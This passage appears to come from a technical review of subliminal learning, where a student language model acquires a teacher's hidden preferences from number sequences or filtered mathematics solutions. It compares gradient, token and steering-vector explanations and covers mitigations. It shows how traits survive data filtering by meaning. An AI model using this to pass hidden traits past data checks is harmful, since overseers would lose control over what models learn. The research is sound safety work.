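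The two-weight model from the discussion of task vectors shows how this can happen. Its output is w1x1 + w2x2, and the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1). Let the trait be a high output on the input (1, 0), and suppose that learning it changes the teacher's weights to (3, 1). The student then trains to match the teacher on only one input, (1, 1), where the student outputs 2 and the teacher outputs 4. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally until they reach (2, 2) and the outputs match. The student's output on (1, 0), which was not in its training data, has now risen from 1 to 2, halfway to the teacher's 3.

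A student that starts with weights (1, 5) outputs 6 on the input (1, 1). To match the teacher's 4, it moves to (0, 4), and its output on (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0, away from the teacher's 3. The first student, which shared the teacher's starting weights, still doesn't become an exact copy. Its output on (0, 1) rises from 1 to 2, while the teacher's stayed at 1.

### What one small step leaves open

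The argument covers a single small step from θ0. After that step, the student has different weights and derivatives, and the inner product may become negative. It may also be too small to matter. Most of the language-model experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and this rescaling can reverse the sign of the inner product even on the first step. The argument also applies directly only to teachers that acquired the trait through training, whereas in the basic experiment the teacher's weights don't change, because its preference for wolves comes from an instruction in the prompt.

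In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether gradient alignment lasts over many training steps. They used a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. This also changed the extra outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and, without training on any digits, learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

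Over 100 runs, the students still recognised 55.28% of test digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient from matching the extra outputs with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), but their inner product was positive on 78% of steps. This very slight alignment, repeated over many steps, seems to have been enough for the students to learn to recognise digits.

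To test whether this bias caused the effect, the researchers removed it. Whenever the student's gradient had a positive inner product with the digit gradient, they subtracted the component along the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The test is one-sided because it removed the components that favoured digit recognition but kept those that opposed it. Removing both would have been fairer, but the result is still good evidence that the student learned digits through the weak alignment.

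The three extra outputs have no meaning apart from the weights they depend on, so a student can learn about digits from them only if its own extra outputs are connected to its digit outputs in much the same way as the teacher's are. Stanton and colleagues found that sharing the teacher's random starting weights did not help a student match its teacher. This seems to contradict the digit result, but their students trained directly on the teacher's class probabilities for images, which can teach a student from any starting point.

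### Tokens or a steering vector?

The gradient argument doesn't identify what in the numbers carries the preference or what changes inside the student. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some tokens are "entangled". A language model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its last layer, so it cannot set every token's probability independently, a limit that resembles superposition. Making "owl" more likely may therefore also make "087" more likely. A teacher that has a preference for owls would then write "087" more often, and training on "087" would make the student more likely to say "owl".

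Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the preference still transferred when they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They attributed the transfer to "divergence tokens", the places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they masked these tokens during the student's training, the preference no longer transferred. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how training on a few unexpected digits gives the student a preference for owls.

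Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v_teacher = average activations with the trait instruction − average activations with a neutral one

v_student = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before

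The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the instruction was still in the prompt. When they removed the instruction and added v_teacher instead, students acquired the preference. In a trained student, resetting the activations along v_student to their original values removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

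This account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.752 between how often adding v_teacher made the original model name the animal and how often a student named it after training. Steering never made the model name four of the animals, and none of those four transferred. Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but showed no recognisable trait because those vectors had no particular meaning.

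With steering vectors, the shared-start argument may also cover teachers that are only given an instruction. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations roughly as a small change in its weights would, and the student can imitate the shift by changing its own weights. This explanation is incomplete even for language models, because adding v_student to the original Qwen model did not reproduce the whole preference.

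The steering-vector explanation also fails for the digit network. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing that layer's biases, so Blank and colleagues trained only the student's biases. Its accuracy stayed close to 10%. They conclude that steering vectors explain subliminal learning in language models but not in this network. Subliminal learning may therefore have at least two mechanisms.

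### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artefact of LoRA. They trained students with adapters of ranks 1 to 512. The table shows how often the students' answers contained the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
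| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Each preference transfers best at an intermediate rank. It transfers little or not at all at rank 512, and not at all with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in three models. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers by learning either the distribution of digits directly or the preference that produced it, and that it learns the preference only at some ranks.

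One weakness of this experiment is that Nief and colleagues list only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴. They also kept the factor α/r at 1, and the change BA is a sum of r terms, so each step tends to be larger at higher ranks. The decline at high ranks may therefore come partly from steps that are too large. Tang and colleagues, whose experiments the next part covers, cite a post by Lawrence Feng titled "Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data".

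Training settings can strongly affect whether a trait transfers, and studies disagree about the role of the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's rescaling, could not transfer a preference in language models, even when it reached a similar training loss. Nief and colleagues did achieve transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Tang and colleagues, who needed a much higher learning rate.

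Other evidence also counts against calling the whole phenomenon a LoRA artefact. The digit students trained all their weights, without adapters. Blank and colleagues also found that students under full fine-tuning could pick up behaviours such as talking like a pirate from numbers generated by a steered teacher, though less often than with LoRA. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that LoRA makes animal preferences much easier to transfer in these chat models.

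### Switching the adapter on for one word

The effect also depends on the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the students in the table were trained and tested with it. When Nief and colleagues tested them with a prompt that identified them as ChatGPT instead, "wolf" appeared in 15.5% to 19.9% of answers at ranks from 2 to 256. Students trained with an empty system prompt answered "wolf" at almost the same rate under the ChatGPT prompt, so this is probably the model's usual rate under that prompt rather than a sign of transfer. Students both trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt answered "wolf" up to 97.9% of the time.

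To find out why the prompt matters, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapter on and off at different positions in the text. A layer with an adapter computes

W0x + s × BAx

where x is the activation at one position. Normally s is 1 everywhere, but one can set it to 0 at any position, and the layer then works there exactly as it did before fine-tuning. With s = 1 only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the students for cats and eagles showed most of their new preference. With s = 0 at "Qwen" and 1 everywhere else, they showed very little.

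The adapters that mattered most were in the feedforward layers in the first half of the network. The student apparently learned to add a signal when it processed the word "Qwen", and attention then carried this signal to the answer. The word appeared in every training example, so a change at that position could influence all the numbers. The change isn't triggered when the prompt lacks the word. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the formatting markers that separate the turns of a conversation played the same role as "Qwen".

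In another test, the researchers copied feedforward outputs from a student into the original model, which had the ChatGPT prompt. This reproduced the preference from many positions, so the signal does not depend on the word "Qwen" once the student has produced it. Copying from the last position before the answer did not work, which suggests that attention in later layers must still process the signal.

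Nief and colleagues note that adapters at different positions may interfere with one another, so another set of positions might still be able to produce the preference even though the effect is weak with "Qwen" switched off. But the localisation fits the steering-vector account, as does their finding that the strongest single direction in the adapter produces most of the effect at ranks below 64.

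### Teachers and students with different origins

If subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, a student built from a different model should not acquire the trait. Blank and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen models. A model with 7 billion parameters output "cat" 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% after training on numbers generated by a copy of itself that favored cats. For students of four other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

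Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report the opposite in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. These were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no chat training. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured the probability of the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

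The table's first column of figures gives the share of students that scored above every control, and the second gives the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
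| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different random start and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, many more students beat all the controls than chance would predict, so a shared start is not necessary. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which shows only that a shared start helps. In that argument, θ0 is the finished model that both teacher and student start from, and only the pairs in the "same model" rows share it. Models with the same random start but a different data order have different weights by the end of pretraining. The large drop from the "same model" rows to the rows that share only a random start is good evidence that sharing θ0 matters a great deal.

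The table also makes the conflict with Blank and colleagues look smaller. When both the random start and the data order differed, about four out of five Pythia students did no better than the best control, and half of the rest gained less than one point. Blank and colleagues could easily have missed gains that small. But some gains in that row were large, up to 61.1 points, so the average doesn't describe every pair of models.

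### Do base models or soft labels explain the conflict?

Tang and colleagues also tried soft labels. The student wrote short continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for the next token at each position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families.

Soft labels can't explain the whole disagreement, because the students in the table were trained only on the numbers. Training on soft labels is also a less convincing case of subliminal learning. The researchers removed texts that mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities at each position still included one for "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer between copies of the same model. It eliminated almost all transfer from a Pythia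 model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million, so most of the transfer in that direction seems to be ordinary distillation of the word "bear".

Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with artificial ones. They drew each number independently, based on how often it came first in the teacher's answers, so its position carried no information. In Pythia base models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In earlier tests on chat models, by contrast, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers had removed most of the effect. A student built from a different model might learn more easily from number frequencies than from patterns that depend on one model's internal workings.

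This explanation is plausible but unproven. In OLMo, the artificial sequences produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer, yet preferences still passed between different OLMo models. The experiments also differ in other ways. The base-model teachers learned their preference through fine-tuning, whereas most of the chat-model teachers were given theirs in an instruction. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A direct comparison would run the same tests on the base and chat versions of one model.

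Tang and colleagues report transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, so transfer in language models doesn't always require LoRA. But this model is more than forty times smaller than the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used. The main experiments between different models used LoRA students, so the evidence for transfer without LoRA and the evidence for transfer without a shared starting point come from separate tests.

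Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to pass on a preference is separate from its ability to acquire one. They tested copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining. The copy from step 85,000 passed its preference to later copies but acquired little from any teacher. A failed transfer may therefore be due to the teacher, the student or both.

### An emerald teacher and a green student

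A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher has. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30. For each possible answer, they calculated

gain = average of log(probability after training / probability before)

over ten questions. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". Across 900 tests with different models, types of preference and kinds of training data, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 678, or about 75%.

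The transfer is more specific than that figure suggests. With 30 possible answers, the teacher's own answer would come first about 3% of the time by chance, but it came first in about 25% of tests. The other gains were larger for related answers, such as colours of similar hue, than for unrelated ones. All the teachers and students shared a starting model, so these results don't show whether the same pattern would appear between different models.

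We would expect this kind of spillover from the gradient argument. The student's step is in the direction JᵀJD, not D, so it can also change outputs that the teacher's training did not change, as in the two-weight example.

Zhao and Zhong used this pattern to test the rival accounts, comparing the gains in 12 sets of experiments with Qwen against each account's predictions. Two measures based on entangled tokens correlated only weakly with the gains (−0.13 to 0.44). Adding the teacher's activation shift to the original model predicted the gains much better (correlations of 0.35 to 0.81). The comparison favours steering vectors, although the token measures covered only the first number (or other item) in each answer and so may have missed signals in longer sequences.

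### Why filtering by meaning fails

Subliminal learning shows that filtering training data by meaning doesn't determine which of the teacher's traits a student acquires. People usually control what a student learns by choosing its training data, assuming that data about numbers teaches only about numbers. But when Blank and colleagues had another language model discard number sequences with any possible link to cats, even a 9 because cats are said to have nine lives, students still acquired the teacher's preference for cats.

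Useful training data can carry a hidden trait in the same way. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that preferred a particular animal write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong solutions and any that mentioned the animal, then trained students on the rest. For Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy in mathematics by 23.9 points and the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 13.32 points. The same solutions taught both, so sorting them by topic could not have kept the mathematics and removed the preference. Gradient routing by topic would face the same problem, because every solution would be labelled "mathematics".

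The preference may be easier to isolate inside the student than in the data. Nief and colleagues could switch most of it off at a single word, and Blank and colleagues could remove more than half of it along a single direction, but both groups had to know which trait to look for.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge. During the first pass through the data, they penalised differences between the student's predictions and the original model's, then gradually relaxed the penalty. Averaged over five models, the increase in the probability of the teacher's animal fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while the gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2.

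When Kitkana and Arora applied the same method to the digit network, it mostly delayed the effect, and final accuracy on digits fell only from 55.28% to 48.97%. This result is not directly comparable with that of Yanagisawa and colleagues, because they averaged the probability of the animal over all of training, so a delay alone would also lower their figure.
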